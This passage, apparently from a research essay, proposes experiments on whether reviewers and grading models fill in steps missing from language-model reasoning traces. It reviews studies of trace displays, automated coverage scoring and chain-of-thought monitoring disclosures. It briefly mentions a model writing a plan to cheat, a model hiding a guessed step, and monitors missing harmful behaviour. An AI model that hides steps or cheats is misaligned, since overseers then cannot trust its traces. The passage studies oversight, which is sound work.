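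Nikankin and colleagues ran a better test, using only problems that a model got wrong at least four times out of five without reasoning. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge from the traces whether individual steps were important or removable. Even with full context, it was right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Simple classifiers that used the model's activations reached at least 80%. That comparison may favor the classifiers, because the researchers had used the model's internal signals to decide which steps were important. Gemini's low score still suggests that important steps can be hard to recognize from the text, even when the model needed its trace to solve the problem.

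The reply is therefore stronger for some kinds of review than for others. If a model has to write out a plan to cheat, a monitor can catch it by noticing the plan, without knowing which sentence led to which. A reviewer who wants to explain how the model reached its answer also needs to know how the sentences connect. If the text was necessary, it carried some of the reasoning, but she still has to work out which sentences did.

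## How to test whether reviewers fill in gaps

Sun and colleagues deleted steps from solutions but collected only grades, so a full mark could come from a reader who supplied the missing step or from one who skipped over the gap. The memory experiments asked people what they believed they had seen or read, but used stories and films. A study could show whether reviewers fill in missing reasoning by deleting steps from traces and then asking reviewers what they believed they had read, but nobody appears to have run one.

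The closest 2026 study is Lim, Shin and Hong's *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* They showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, sometimes with a planted error. Participants located the faulty step, then chose the type of error from five options. One option was "missing reasoning step", but it was never the right answer, because every planted error was a wrong calculation or a wrong premise. The researchers included it to catch people who were merely suspicious. They also asked about the structure of the reasoning and people's trust in it, but not about what people thought the text had contained.

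### Nine versions of one trace

Suppose that Henry rides at 10 miles an hour, and the question is how long he took to ride from his first stop to his second. A complete trace could have three lines:

1. After the first stop, 60 − 20 = 40 miles remained.
2. The distance between the stops was 40 − 15 = 25 miles.
3. At 10 miles an hour, the 25 miles between the stops took 2.5 hours.

Another version leaves out line 2, and a third does the same but begins the last line with "Therefore". If that word prompts readers to work out the missing subtraction, more of them should later believe they read it. If it only reassures them, as "because" seems to have done in the text about spray cans, they should give higher grades, but their memory of the text should stay the same.

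The last line also has three versions: correct, wrong (26 miles and 2.6 hours), and hidden. Combined with the three versions of the steps, this makes nine conditions. The wrong last line contradicts line 2 when line 2 is present, so that condition shows whether people are paying attention. If line 2 is missing, only readers who work out the distance themselves have a reason to object to 26 miles.

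The reason for hiding the last line comes from research on soccer videos. Papenmeier, Brockhoff and Huff (2019), in *Filling the gap despite full attention*, told 64 students that half the clips would lack the moment when a player kicked or released the ball. The students only had to report whether they had seen that moment. They still reported seeing it when it was missing, and did so more often if the next shot showed the ball in flight than if it showed something unrelated. This happened whether they responded during the clip or after it.

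In a second experiment, with 40 students, a blank white screen replaced the next shot in half the clips. The extra false reports occurred only when viewers saw the ball in flight, so viewers were inferring the kick from that shot rather than predicting it from earlier ones. If people read traces in the same way, they should falsely remember line 2 more often when they can see line 3.

The experimenter has to hide all of line 3, because "25 miles" would reveal the missing result even without the final answer. Henry's original problem would not work here, since its deleted step contains the answer and the complete trace would reveal it. The comparison with soccer is also imperfect, because people who read a trace have already seen the question, which mentions the 15 miles, so some will expect the subtraction before they reach the end.

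### Controls and grading instructions

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) shows why these tests need controls. Four AI models judged worked solutions and passed 78% to 99% of those with a deleted step. But one of the models answered "valid" to 148 of 150 items, so we can't tell from its results whether it misses gaps in particular. The largest model's results are more informative because it did object to another kind of flaw. It flagged 29.3% of the solutions with an invented fact, compared with 4.7% of those with a deleted step and 2.0% of the intact ones.

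Madiraju also points out that he asked the models whether the answer followed, not whether the solution showed every step. A model could therefore reasonably pass a solution whose missing step is easy to infer. He recommends adding solutions with known errors, such as bad arithmetic, and explicitly telling the models to check for completeness.

An experiment with people should include some traces that have an error in a written step, such as 60 − 20 = 30, but end with the correct answer. Half the participants should grade whether the answer follows. The other half should get a stricter instruction, to grade whether the trace shows every step the answer needs. Someone who notices the gap and excuses it should give a lower grade under the stricter instruction, but someone who believes the correct subtraction is in the text should not. The stricter instruction may also make people read more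 carefully, so lower grades alone would not prove that people notice the gap under the looser one.

### Five measures, in order

1. **Grade.** With the trace on screen, the reader grades it from 0 to 3.
2. **Marking.** The reader clicks on any place where a line lacks the support it needs, or confirms that there is none.
3. **Recognition.** The trace disappears. The reader sees several steps one at a time and rates each from "sure it was absent" to "sure it was present".
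4. **Attribution.** For each step, the reader chooses among four sources: the text stated it, the model did it without writing it down, the reader worked it out, or nobody did it.
5. **Reconstruction.** The reader writes out how the solution got from the question to the answer.

Reviewers give their grade before they are asked about gaps, because any such question would prompt them to look for gaps. According to *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, this kind of prompt can make people less likely to overlook missing information.

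*Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, 2018) describes how questions in the middle of an experiment can change its results. In one study, sadness made people less satisfied with their lives, but the effect disappeared if they first answered questions about their feelings. People who had just passed a trick question commonly used to check attention spent longer on later tests of analytic thinking and answered more reflectively. Levy and colleagues put three attention checks among their 50 questions about traces, but in a study of gaps, such checks could make readers more vigilant than usual. The traces with wrong endings or bad arithmetic can check attention without looking like a test of it.

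The marking task creates a similar problem, because participants look for missing support just before the memory test. It also affects how they read every later trace, since they now know what the experimenter is interested in. One solution is to have everyone grade six traces without any other questions. After the sixth, half the participants mark missing support in it and the other half skip that task. The trace then disappears, and everyone answers the remaining questions about it. Comparing the two groups shows how much the marking task changed what people remembered. Participants could then answer all five kinds of question about further traces, but the researchers should analyze those responses separately.

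### Measuring recognition and attribution

*Seeing the unseen?* (Brockhoff, Huff and colleagues, 2016) provides a model for the recognition test. After each soccer clip, viewers judged seven pictures: three from the clip, three from elsewhere in the match and one of the moment of contact. For Henry's trace, the list could include a line that was present (60 − 20 = 40), the deleted line (40 − 15 = 25), a true and relevant line that never appeared (60 − 15 = 45) and a false one (40 + 15 = 55). The instructions should say that a step counts as present even if it was worded differently, because people forget exact words quickly.

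When reviewers are tested on their memory of a chain of thought, the false items need to be about the same problem. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people developed ideas for solving everyday problems, some alone and some with a chatbot, and took a memory test about a week later. They correctly rejected 81.8% of unfamiliar texts about new problems but only 60.8% of those about problems they had worked on. False items about a different problem would therefore make reviewers' memories look better than they are.

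The same study is a useful model for measuring attribution. For each text, participants first said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they said whether the idea was their own or came with AI support, answered the same question about the wording, and rated their confidence in both answers. When they had come up with the idea alone but written the text with the chatbot, they identified the source of the idea correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 92% when they had done both alone. They must have credited many of their own ideas to the AI. A reviewer who credited her own subtraction to a model would be making the same kind of mistake, although she would be answering after minutes rather than a week.

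Some correct answers are lucky guesses. Zindulka and colleagues separated memory from guessing with a multinomial processing tree, a model that treats each response as the result of a few hidden steps. Let s be the probability that someone who recognizes an item also remembers its source, and b the probability of guessing "AI" otherwise. For a participant's own idea, the chance of the right answer is then:

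P(correct) = s + (1 − s)(1 − b)

The researchers estimated s at 0.39 and b at 0.43 for ideas, so the expected proportion of correct answers is 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.57, or about 0.74. Nearly half of those correct answers would have been guesses. A study of traces would need a larger model because there would be four possible sources, and it would need complete traces to estimate how often people correctly attribute a step to the text.

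*Monitoring what is real* proposes that memories carry no label of their source, so people infer it from features such as sensory detail or a record of their own mental effort. Working out an easy step, such as a simple subtraction, leaves little record of effort. If this account applies to traces, people should credit easy missing steps to the text more often than steps they struggled to work out. Researchers could test this by deleting steps of varying difficulty.

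The written reconstruction is a useful check on recognition because the two can disagree. In *False Memories for Ending of Events*, people who recalled how short films ended sometimes added events beyond the real ending. But when they rewatched the films and marked where each had ended, they tended to choose a point that was too early. They had probably made up plausible endings without believing they had seen them. A reader who writes "40 − 15" in a reconstruction may likewise be working it out for the first time, so the instructions should ask people to label anything they add. Readers will also have seen the subtraction in the recognition list before they write, so a separate group could write their reconstructions immediately after grading.

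### What each reader would do

All six kinds of reader described earlier would give full marks to the trace that is missing line 2 but ends correctly. The table shows how the other measures could distinguish them, and which results would be evidence against the idea that reviewers fill in gaps.

| Reader | Grade if the ending uses 26 | Marks the gap | Recognition of 40 − 15 | Attribution | Reconstruction |
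|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misremembered the step | Low | No | Present | The text | Gives it as a written line |
| Assumed a silent step | Low | Perhaps | Absent | The model | Describes it as the model's work |
| Never noticed the gap | Low only if she did the sum | No | Unsure | Unsure | Jumps from 40 to 25, or notices the gap while writing |
| Noticed and excused it | Low if she did the sum | Yes | Absent | Herself or nobody | Leaves it out or labels it as added |
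| Solved the problem alone | Low | Perhaps | Absent or unsure | Herself | Gives her own method |
| Trusted the source | Full | No | A guess | A guess | Vague, or copies what she remembers |
| Result against filling in | 26 passes as often as 25 | Most who approve have marked the gap | No more common than for 60 − 15, or when line 3 is hidden | Mostly the reader or nobody | Omits the step or labels it as added |

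Researchers can't answer the question from any single column. Someone who knows the text lacked the subtraction can still believe the model performed it, so low false recognition would rule out only the first kind of reader. Strong evidence against filling in would require that people who approved the trace rarely recall seeing the missing step and rarely attribute it to the model. Researchers would also need to show that the same test detects false memories in material known to produce them, such as sentences that imply an outcome. Otherwise, a negative result could mean the test was insensitive.

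The recognition scores could also mislead if people disagree about what a line "contained". The complete trace provides a check, because people should recognize its second line more often than they falsely recognize that line when it was deleted. Calculating d′ as before measures how well they can tell the two versions apart. When Brockhoff and colleagues told viewers to watch for the missing moment, d′ averaged 2.75 when the next shot was unrelated and 1.44 when it implied the contact.

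A reviewer's confidence rating may be poor evidence that a trace included a step. Papenmeier and colleagues found no sign that viewers were especially unsure when they falsely reported seeing a kick that the next camera shot implied.

### How many people the study would need

Consider the trace without line 2. Suppose 50% of readers say that the missing subtraction was present when line 3 is hidden, and 65% do so when they can see it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the usual approximation for the number of responses in each condition is:

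n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If p₁ is 0.50 and p₂ is 0.65, the terms in square brackets add up to 0.4775, and the squared difference is 0.0225. The formula then gives about 167 independent responses per condition, or 334 for this comparison. If each person contributes one response, all nine conditions would take about 1,500 people. Researchers with less money could run only the two conditions they need to compare.

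Several responses from one person are not independent, because some people say "present" more readily than others. If each person gives m responses in the same condition, and the correlation between those responses is r, the required number of responses is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. With six responses each and a correlation of 0.2, it doubles to 334 per condition, which would take 56 people. This design needs far fewer people, but most of the responses would come from people who already knew about the memory test.

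Reusing the same trace many times creates a similar problem, because one odd deletion could produce the whole effect. Sun and colleagues' dataset contains 228 solutions with a deleted step, and about half are for grade-school problems. Many would need changes, because the deleted step must come before a line that the experimenter can hide.

The required sample size depends most on the assumed effect. If the effect were as large as in Strickland and Keil's first film experiment (74% against 51%), about 66 responses per condition would be enough. Detecting a five-point difference, from 50% to 55%, would require about 1,560 per condition. A study with 167 people per condition could easily miss a small effect, so its write-up should include the range of effects that the results don't rule out. If "Therefore" increased the influence of the visible ending by 15 percentage points, detecting that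 increase would take about twice as many people per condition as a simple comparison.

### Planted gaps and natural ones

When researchers delete a step from a trace, they know what is missing and can compare the edited trace with the complete one. But because the model did write that step, the experiment can show only that a reviewer made an unsupported assumption, not how often such assumptions are false.

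Testing traces with natural gaps would also help. A specialist could write in the missing step to make a complete version of each trace, for example by adding the proof that Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out of its Putnam solution. If readers responded to natural gaps as they did to planted ones, later studies could reasonably use planted gaps instead.

Researchers should delete a step that later lines require and that the trace doesn't repeat elsewhere, rather than choosing one at random. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports that errors in individual steps seldom affect a model's final answer. In a sample of 30 faulty steps that later reasoning did not use, the model had moved to a different strategy in 40% of cases and corrected itself in a third. Removing a step like these might leave no gap for reviewers to fill.

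Specialists also need to agree that leaving out a step is a fault. Li and colleagues had people sort cases into five types of unfaithful reasoning, and their agreement was 0.71 on a scale that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. That is fairly good, but the categories were not specifically about gaps. Mathematicians' mixed verdicts on The Gap suggest that agreement about omissions could be lower. Researchers could state which facts a solution may assume, have several specialists mark each trace independently, and use the cases on which nearly all agree. The disputed traces would be worth studying separately.

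The people who check the materials should not take part in the main experiment. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* describes a study of misleading summaries of opponents' arguments in which 81 separate participants checked the summaries. They judged the misleading summaries inaccurate and the faithful ones accurate. Because this group did the checking, the main participants never had to answer a question that might reveal what the researchers were testing.

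### Trained reviewers and longer traces

Training may not stop reviewers from filling in gaps. Brockhoff and colleagues compared novices, amateur soccer players, and referees who officiated at international matches for FIFA, the sport's governing body. Both experienced groups recognized ordinary pictures from the clips better than novices did, but all three groups tended to report seeing a missing ball contact when the footage that followed implied it. The data favored no difference between the groups in this tendency by about five to one. Each experienced group had fewer than 20 people, so a modest difference could still exist.

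Everyone knows what a kick looks like, however, so filling in the missing moment required no special knowledge of soccer, whereas filling in many gaps in traces does require special knowledge. An experiment should recruit both professional trace reviewers and ordinary users, and remove some steps that anyone could supply and some that only a specialist could. Specialists might fill in the easy steps no more often than others do, but fill in more of the hard ones. Their marks would show whether they also notice more gaps.

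The length of the reasoning could also change the results. The reasoning that Lim and colleagues showed people averaged fewer than four steps. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), users described models' reasoning as too long and repetitive, and several could not trace conclusions back to their premises. One complained of "abrupt jumps", so people do notice some gaps without being asked about them. One user first judged whether the overall plan was reasonable, while another concentrated on key assumptions and results.

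To study the effect of length, researchers could place the same three lines about Henry in a short trace and in one several pages long. They could also vary the distance between the gap and the line that depends on it. Participants should be able to scroll back as they would at work, and the software should record whether they do. That record would separate people who forgot what the trace contained from those who never checked.

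Long sessions may be practical. Levy and colleagues' participants answered faster as their test went on, and their accuracy did not fall. But it was barely above guessing on average, so it had little room to fall. A study of gaps should still vary the order of the traces, as Sun and colleagues did with their tasks, and never show anyone two versions of the same problem.

### Beyond mathematics

Researchers can use a written rule to decide which steps an agent's trace needs. Suppose a company requires an agent to check that no other program uses a file before deleting it. In its trace, the agent notes that the file is old and then reports deleting it. Researchers can ask reviewers whether the trace mentioned the required check (a recognition test) and whether the agent made it (an attribution question). A reviewer who answers yes to either has filled in a step that matters for safety.

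Medical notes allow another kind of test, because researchers can compare a note with a transcript of the consultation. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) used AI models to find omissions in AI-written notes. One of the two best methods listed every fact in the transcript and looked for each in the note. Both methods still failed when a restatement of the omitted fact remained elsewhere in the note. Human reviewers could take the same test, with doctors rating how serious each omission was. But a fact missing from a note is not always a step missing from an argument, so the study should use omissions that affect a conclusion in the note, such as leaving out an allergy that affects the choice of drug.

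Clean edits are harder with factual questions. Lim and colleagues planted errors in only two of their six formats for these questions, because editing the others would have required changing the source documents that participants saw. Deleting a premise from a trace raises a similar problem. If the documents still supply the premise, there may be no gap to fill, and researchers would have to delete it from the documents too or choose a different premise.

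### When the missing premise is false

So far, every missing step in Henry's trace has been true. Filling in a false premise is a more serious mistake, and two short arguments could test whether reviewers make it. The first is that 144 is 12 squared and 3 divides 144, so 3 divides 12. The second replaces 3 with 4. Both conclusions are true, and both arguments omit the rule that if the number divides the square of a whole number, it also divides that whole number. As in The Gap, this rule holds for 3 but not for 4.

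A reader who checks only the conclusions will approve both arguments, since 12 is a multiple of 3 and of 4. The recognition test should therefore ask about the rules themselves. Readers who test a premise before supplying it should falsely remember the true rule more often than the false one. If readers remember both equally often and credit both to the model, they are accepting whatever would complete the argument. At the end, the researchers should also ask whether each rule is true. Someone who "remembers" the false rule and then rejects it knew enough to catch the error but did not use that knowledge when she graded the trace.

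## Display changes that could expose gaps

A display could expose the gap in Henry's solution without changing the solution's text. It could list the distances given in the problem and cross each one off when a line of the solution uses it. The 15 miles would still be on the list at the end, which would give a reviewer who hadn't noticed the gap a reason to look for one. This would help less with a reviewer who assumes that the model did the subtraction without writing it down. She needs a display that makes her state whether the model or she herself supplied the step.

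Researchers have tested several new displays on people, but in most of these experiments they added wrong steps to the reasoning rather than removing necessary ones. The results are better evidence about how well people find visible mistakes than about how well they find gaps.

### Graphs, pseudo-code and one step at a time

Readers can miss a gap because they lose track of where a number came from. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents three formats that could help. All three put the problem and a short list of its quantities on the left and the solution on the right. Each quantity keeps the same color wherever it appears, and buttons let the reader move forwards and backwards through the solution. One format keeps the ordinary text but shows a single step at a time. Another turns the steps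 into lines of pseudo-code. The third draws a graph with quantities as nodes and operations as the lines between them.

An accurate graph of Henry's solution would have no line leading out of the 15 miles and no operation labeling the line from 40 to 25.

The researchers tested the formats on undergraduates at two American universities and analyzed results from 125 of them. Each student judged ten solutions to grade-school problems, shown in either one of the formats or plain text. Nine solutions contained a planted error, each of a different type. Students had to identify the faulty step in any solution they thought was wrong.

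| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step located | Average seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Readers did significantly better on verdicts and on locating the error with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text. The time taken did not differ significantly between any two formats.

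The verdicts are weak evidence, because a student who rejected all ten solutions would have scored 90%, more than the graph group did. The location scores are more convincing, because an error is harder to locate by luck. Each student saw only one sound solution, too few to measure false alarms. The paper also prints the same overall test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for verdicts, locations and times. This is almost certainly a copying mistake, though the separate comparisons with plain text do differ, as they should.

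A missing step was one of the nine types of error. Each student saw one solution with a missing step, so each format had only about 31 responses to it. The formats did not differ significantly on this or any other error type. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the benefit extends across all nine types, but a sample this small can't establish that for missing steps. The task was also awkward for gaps because a missing step has no number for a student to report.

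The study also doesn't show which feature helped. The list of quantities and the colors appeared in all three formats, so they may have helped more than the graph itself.

A graph of a real trace has another risk, because a language model has to draw it. In the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tagged the facts, steps and calculations in each solution, and a model then built the page from the tags. The researchers already knew where each error was and had tagged it, which helped preserve it, but nobody will have tagged the gap in a real trace. A model that redraws Henry's solution might join 40 to 25 with a line labeled "−15". The display would then have filled in the missing reasoning, and a reader could accurately report seeing a subtraction on the screen that isn't in the trace.

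Even a correct line doesn't show that the model used one quantity to get the other.

### A tool that flags unsupported steps

The complaint about "abrupt jumps" quoted earlier came from one of nine experienced users who answered a survey before the researchers built their tool, ReasonDiag. The tool, described in *When the Chain Breaks*, is for people who have to find errors in traces of dozens or even hundreds of steps.

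ReasonDiag checks the trace before the reader starts. It splits the text into sentences, and a language model identifies which sentences make checkable claims and which earlier sentences each claim depends on. The tool looks up factual claims on the web. To check the logic, a model translates the premises and conclusion into formulas, and a solver program tests whether the conclusion follows. The researchers intended a step to fail this test if it makes even a small leap or relies on an unstated assumption. The reader then sees a diagram with faulty steps in red and arcs that trace how an error spreads to later steps.

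This comes close to a display that marks every unsupported step, but a solver only tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises, without checking that the trace showed how. If the model lists only "40 miles remain" as the premise for Henry's 25 miles, the step should fail and the gap should appear in red. If the model also lists the position of the second stop, 15 miles before the end, 25 follows and the step should pass. Whether ReasonDiag exposes the gap therefore depends on which facts the model lists as the step's premises.

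The researchers tested the checks on 13 long traces containing 1,171 checkable sentences, in which people had labeled the errors. On average, ReasonDiag caught 80.1% of the errors, but only 30.6% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 with a simpler prompt caught 65.8%, and 43.2% of its flags were correct. At ReasonDiag's average rates, a trace with ten errors would produce about 26 flags, 18 of them false. On the longest trace, ReasonDiag caught every error, but only 5% of its flags were correct. Many false flags occurred in clusters, when the tool misjudged a few early steps and then flagged later steps that depended on them.

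The researchers chose to accept false alarms because a missed error forces the reader to search the whole trace. That makes sense for someone who would otherwise read all of it, but less so for a reviewer with a long queue, who may stop taking the flags seriously. The tool also colors steps that pass its checks green, so a gap it misses looks approved.

Sixteen people then used ReasonDiag on two faulty traces and rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating errors. The paper concludes that the tool helps more than plain text, but nobody in the study did the task with plain text.

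One participant found something very like a gap. DeepSeek-R1 had to identify the New York Yankee with the most walks in 1977 and report how many times he had batted. The participant noticed a prominent group of steps with no connection to the final answer. Following them, he saw that the model had collected figures for a player, Roy White, then dropped him without making the comparison. To notice this in the plain text, a reader would have had to remember, many lines later, that the model had never made the comparison.

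A missing connection is visible only if the diagram is fairly clear, though. Another participant complained that with many crossing lines, "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which". Participants also wanted the tool to distinguish steps that lack evidence from steps that the evidence contradicts. Without that distinction, a reviewer can't tell which problem a step marked in red has.

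### When plain steps work better

Lim and colleagues found that more structure can make errors harder to locate. They compared six formats, produced by prompting GPT-5 in different ways. One prompt asked directly for an answer, and another asked for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Plan-and-Solve asked for a plan and then its execution, while Least-to-Most divided the problem into smaller questions. Of the other two formats, one showed the majority answer from several attempts and the other showed a solution based on a reusable template. Each of the 50 participants checked one problem for errors in all six formats.

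| Format | Error located | False alarms on sound traces | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 |
| Least-to-Most | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 |
| Majority of several attempts | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 |
| Direct answer | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 |
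| Reusable template | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 |

People flagged between 92% and 96% of the flawed traces in every format, but the formats differed in how well people could locate the error. With Plan-and-Solve, people often blamed the wrong step. A plan describes the work before the model does it, which may give readers two places to blame for one mistake.

The location figures leave out people who missed the error or answered "I cannot determine". If those people count as failures, plain steps fall to 21 of 24 (88%) and Plan-and-Solve to 12 of 24 (50%). The difference is still large and unlikely to be due to chance, although it is the most striking of many possible comparisons. The three-response difference in false alarms could easily be luck, and so could Plan-and-Solve's two-vote lead as the most helpful format.

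These results seem to conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues, whose students did worst with plain text. Zhou and colleagues' interactive formats added aids to the same steps, whereas Lim and colleagues compared different texts that GPT-5 wrote from different prompts. The two studies are compatible if readers benefit from help in following the steps but do worse when the text itself becomes more elaborate. The studies also used different planted errors, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

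Neither study provides much evidence about gaps. Lim and colleagues offered "missing reasoning step" as an answer but never deleted a step. When their participants located an error, they chose the right type in only 10 of 21 cases with plain steps and in none of 12 with Plan-and-Solve. Readers might therefore often use a "missing step" button to report other faults, so a tool should also prompt them to write down what is missing.

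### Shorter traces that seem more complete

Readers may lose patience with a long, repetitive trace before they reach the gap. Rewriting the trace makes it easier to read but can remove the evidence of a gap. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people to rate reasoning about questions such as which events in someone's life overlapped. Each person saw five examples of one of four kinds. Some read DeepSeek-R1's full traces, and others read summaries of under 100 words by GPT-4o-mini. A third group read explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the trace and the answer. The last group read short, correct traces that a program generated from the relevant facts.

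Cutting most of the text made the reasoning seem more complete to participants, who rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that there were "no major gaps or missing reasoning steps". The full traces scored 3.33, the explanations 4.26, the summaries 4.54 and the program's traces 4.72.

The participants may have been right. The questions needed only one or two facts, which fit easily into 100 words, and a necessary step can be hard to find among the detours in a full trace. Bhambri and colleagues did not check which versions had gaps, so the ratings can't show whether anyone was misled. They do show that readers can find reasoning more complete when they see less of the original. A product team that used such ratings to choose a display would probably choose summaries, whether or not they hid anything.

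The rewriting prompts didn't ask the model to preserve gaps either. The summary prompt asked for a clear, concise summary that highlighted "key events and outcomes". The explanation prompt told GPT-4o-mini that the answer was correct and asked for the reasoning behind it. A model following either prompt could reasonably insert a linking step that the trace lacked. For Henry, "he subtracted both end sections from the total" would be a natural but false summary.

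Developers could tell the summarizing model to keep the original line numbers and to write "no step given" where the trace jumps. Researchers could test this instruction by deleting steps from a trace before it is summarized and counting how many reappear in the summary. Readers could also check the summary against the original lines if both were displayed side by side, but most commercial products don't show the full trace. A gap-checker that works only from the summary may mistake a step the summary left out for a gap in the model's reasoning.

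### Scoring coverage automatically

Developers could have a model score traces for completeness instead of asking each reader to find gaps. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) describe such a method from Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. A grading model scores each trace from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage. Legibility is how easily the person who asked the question could follow the text. Coverage is whether that person could reach the final answer from the trace without adding any non-trivial steps.

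The grading instructions illustrate the scale with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 3 and 4. The final answer is 5 in every case below.

| What the trace contains | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The Pythagorean theorem and all the arithmetic | 4 | 4 |
| All the arithmetic, but no mention of the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Only "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" | 4 | 2 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |
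| The full solution, then a switch to an invented law that gives 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

The last example gets the highest coverage score because the reasoning that leads to 5 appears somewhere in the trace. That is appropriate for a method meant to check that a monitor could find the necessary reasoning. But a high coverage score doesn't mean that each line follows from the one before, so it is less useful to someone reviewing the argument. In this example, the trace ends by rejecting the answer that the model then gives.

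Emmons and colleagues score only correct answers to hard problems. On easy problems the model may not need the trace, and after a wrong answer a low score might just reflect confusion. So the score does not cover the failed answers that a reviewer often has to investigate.

To validate the grader, the researchers removed larger and larger portions of a complete solution to a chemistry problem. They revised the grading prompt until the grader's scores matched their own, so this step tuned the grader more than it tested it. They then deleted either random paragraphs or a step that a model had identified as important from traces on difficult benchmark questions. Average coverage scores fell, while legibility scores often stayed high.

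The average score can fall even when the grader misses many of the deletions. Suppose every trace loses one necessary step and should score 3 out of 4. If the grader notices only half the deletions, the average still falls from 100% to 87.5%, which looks like success. Developers would need to measure what share of deletions the grader catches and how often it marks down complete traces.

High averages can hide gaps in the same way. The five models the researchers scored had average coverage between 95.3% and 99.4%, and Qwen3 235B had the lowest. If each of its imperfect traces lost a single point, about 19% of all its traces were missing something. The grader's comments describe some of these cases, including traces where Qwen3 appeared to guess a crucial step and hide the guess.

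The main doubt about the method is that a good grader can also fill gaps. All the reasoning models that Sun and colleagues tested did poorly on deleted steps. The coverage prompt is more explicit than that study's grading scale, which may help. It instructs the grader to judge whether a person could follow the trace "without any additional reasoning". But Emmons and colleagues concede that the steps a trace may skip depend implicitly on the grader's ability. A stronger grader finds more steps trivial, so coverage scores could rise when a developer upgrades its grader, even if the traces stay the same or get worse.

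Keeping the same grader from year to year would make the scores comparable, and people with the user's level of knowledge could check a sample. The researchers repeated their scoring with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and got similar results. This reduces the concern about favoritism, but two models from the same family may overlook the same gaps. For now, a falling coverage score is a useful warning, but a high score is weak evidence that a particular trace is complete.

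### What developers could disclose

A reviewer outside the company can't run any of these checks without the original trace. In their November 2026 report, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman propose that developers give qualified outsiders access to raw traces and to relevant details of a model's architecture. They also want developers to report the legibility and faithfulness of traces, how much harmful behavior monitors miss, and how much the trace helps a monitor compared with the model's actions alone.

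Access to raw traces would let reviewers check whether a step missing from a summary was in the original. But rivals could train on the traces, and some contain dangerous information, so Davies and Bearman would limit access to groups such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has already examined some developers' raw traces under agreed terms.

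The proposal leaves out coverage. Davies and Bearman scored 21 possible disclosures on how informative and practical they were, then chose the best for each condition that monitoring depends on. For the readability condition, legibility tied at 18 points with an entry that combined coverage and verbosity. They chose legibility because it measures readability directly. That is reasonable for their question, but in the triangle example, a trace containing only "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" has perfect legibility, so a developer could report excellent legibility for traces that skip most of the argument.

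Their tests of faithfulness might catch some of these omissions, such as a trace that omits a hint that changed the answer, but would not necessarily catch a missing justification. Reporting coverage next to legibility would take little extra work, since one grader can produce both scores. Davies and Bearman also ask developers to calibrate the legibility grader against human ratings, and this calibration is even more important for a coverage grader.

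### Displays that researchers have not tested on gaps

The remaining ideas are based on what earlier experiments suggest about how readers fill gaps, but no study covered here has tested them on traces with deleted steps.

A display could hide every line that reveals a missing step's result and ask the reader what the visible steps establish so far, because a correct ending may make the missing step seem present. In the Henry example, the reader should say that 40 miles remain after the first stop. When the 25 appears, she can compare it with what she wrote and notice that a step is missing. But if she works out 25 herself, the answer will seem to confirm her reasoning, and she may credit the model with a subtraction that she did.

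**Asking for the reader's reasoning first.** A reviewer who outlines a solution before she sees the trace has a list of steps to look for, much like the graduate students who listed a task's requirements before judging completeness. Lim and colleagues cite 2021 work by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that "cognitive forcing" (interface features that push people to think for themselves) can reduce overreliance on AI. But the reviewer could still miss gaps, because once she has solved the problem she may simply compare answers and approve. So the display should ask her to match each of her steps to a line in the trace. Her "40 − 15" would have no match, and she would have to leave it marked as her own. If the model used a different method, some of her steps would be unmatched even though nothing is missing, so she would also need an option for "the trace does this another way".

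**Requiring a cited line for every claim.** Before approving "he rode 25 miles between the stops", the reader would have to click the lines or facts that support it and name the operation that connects them. She could click the 40 and the 15, but she would find no line that subtracts one from the other. If she didn't have to name the operation, she could cite the problem statement and move on. Having the model supply the citations would save time, but it could cite a line that doesn't support the claim or one that played no part in its answer, and tidy references might make readers less careful.

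**Marking unsupported steps.** ReasonDiag already does a version of this, but it uses the same red for several kinds of fault. A display aimed at gaps could leave a blank between two lines, labeled "no step shown here", and let the reader open a suggested repair in a different color. This would help a reviewer who might otherwise mistake her own inference for part of the text, because the display would show where the step was missing and who supplied it. This approach depends entirely on finding the gap.

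The experiment proposed earlier on Henry's trace could compare each of these displays with plain text. A useful display should make reviewers better at detecting gaps, not just more suspicious, and should reduce how often they credit the model with steps they supplied themselves.

### The cost in time and false alarms

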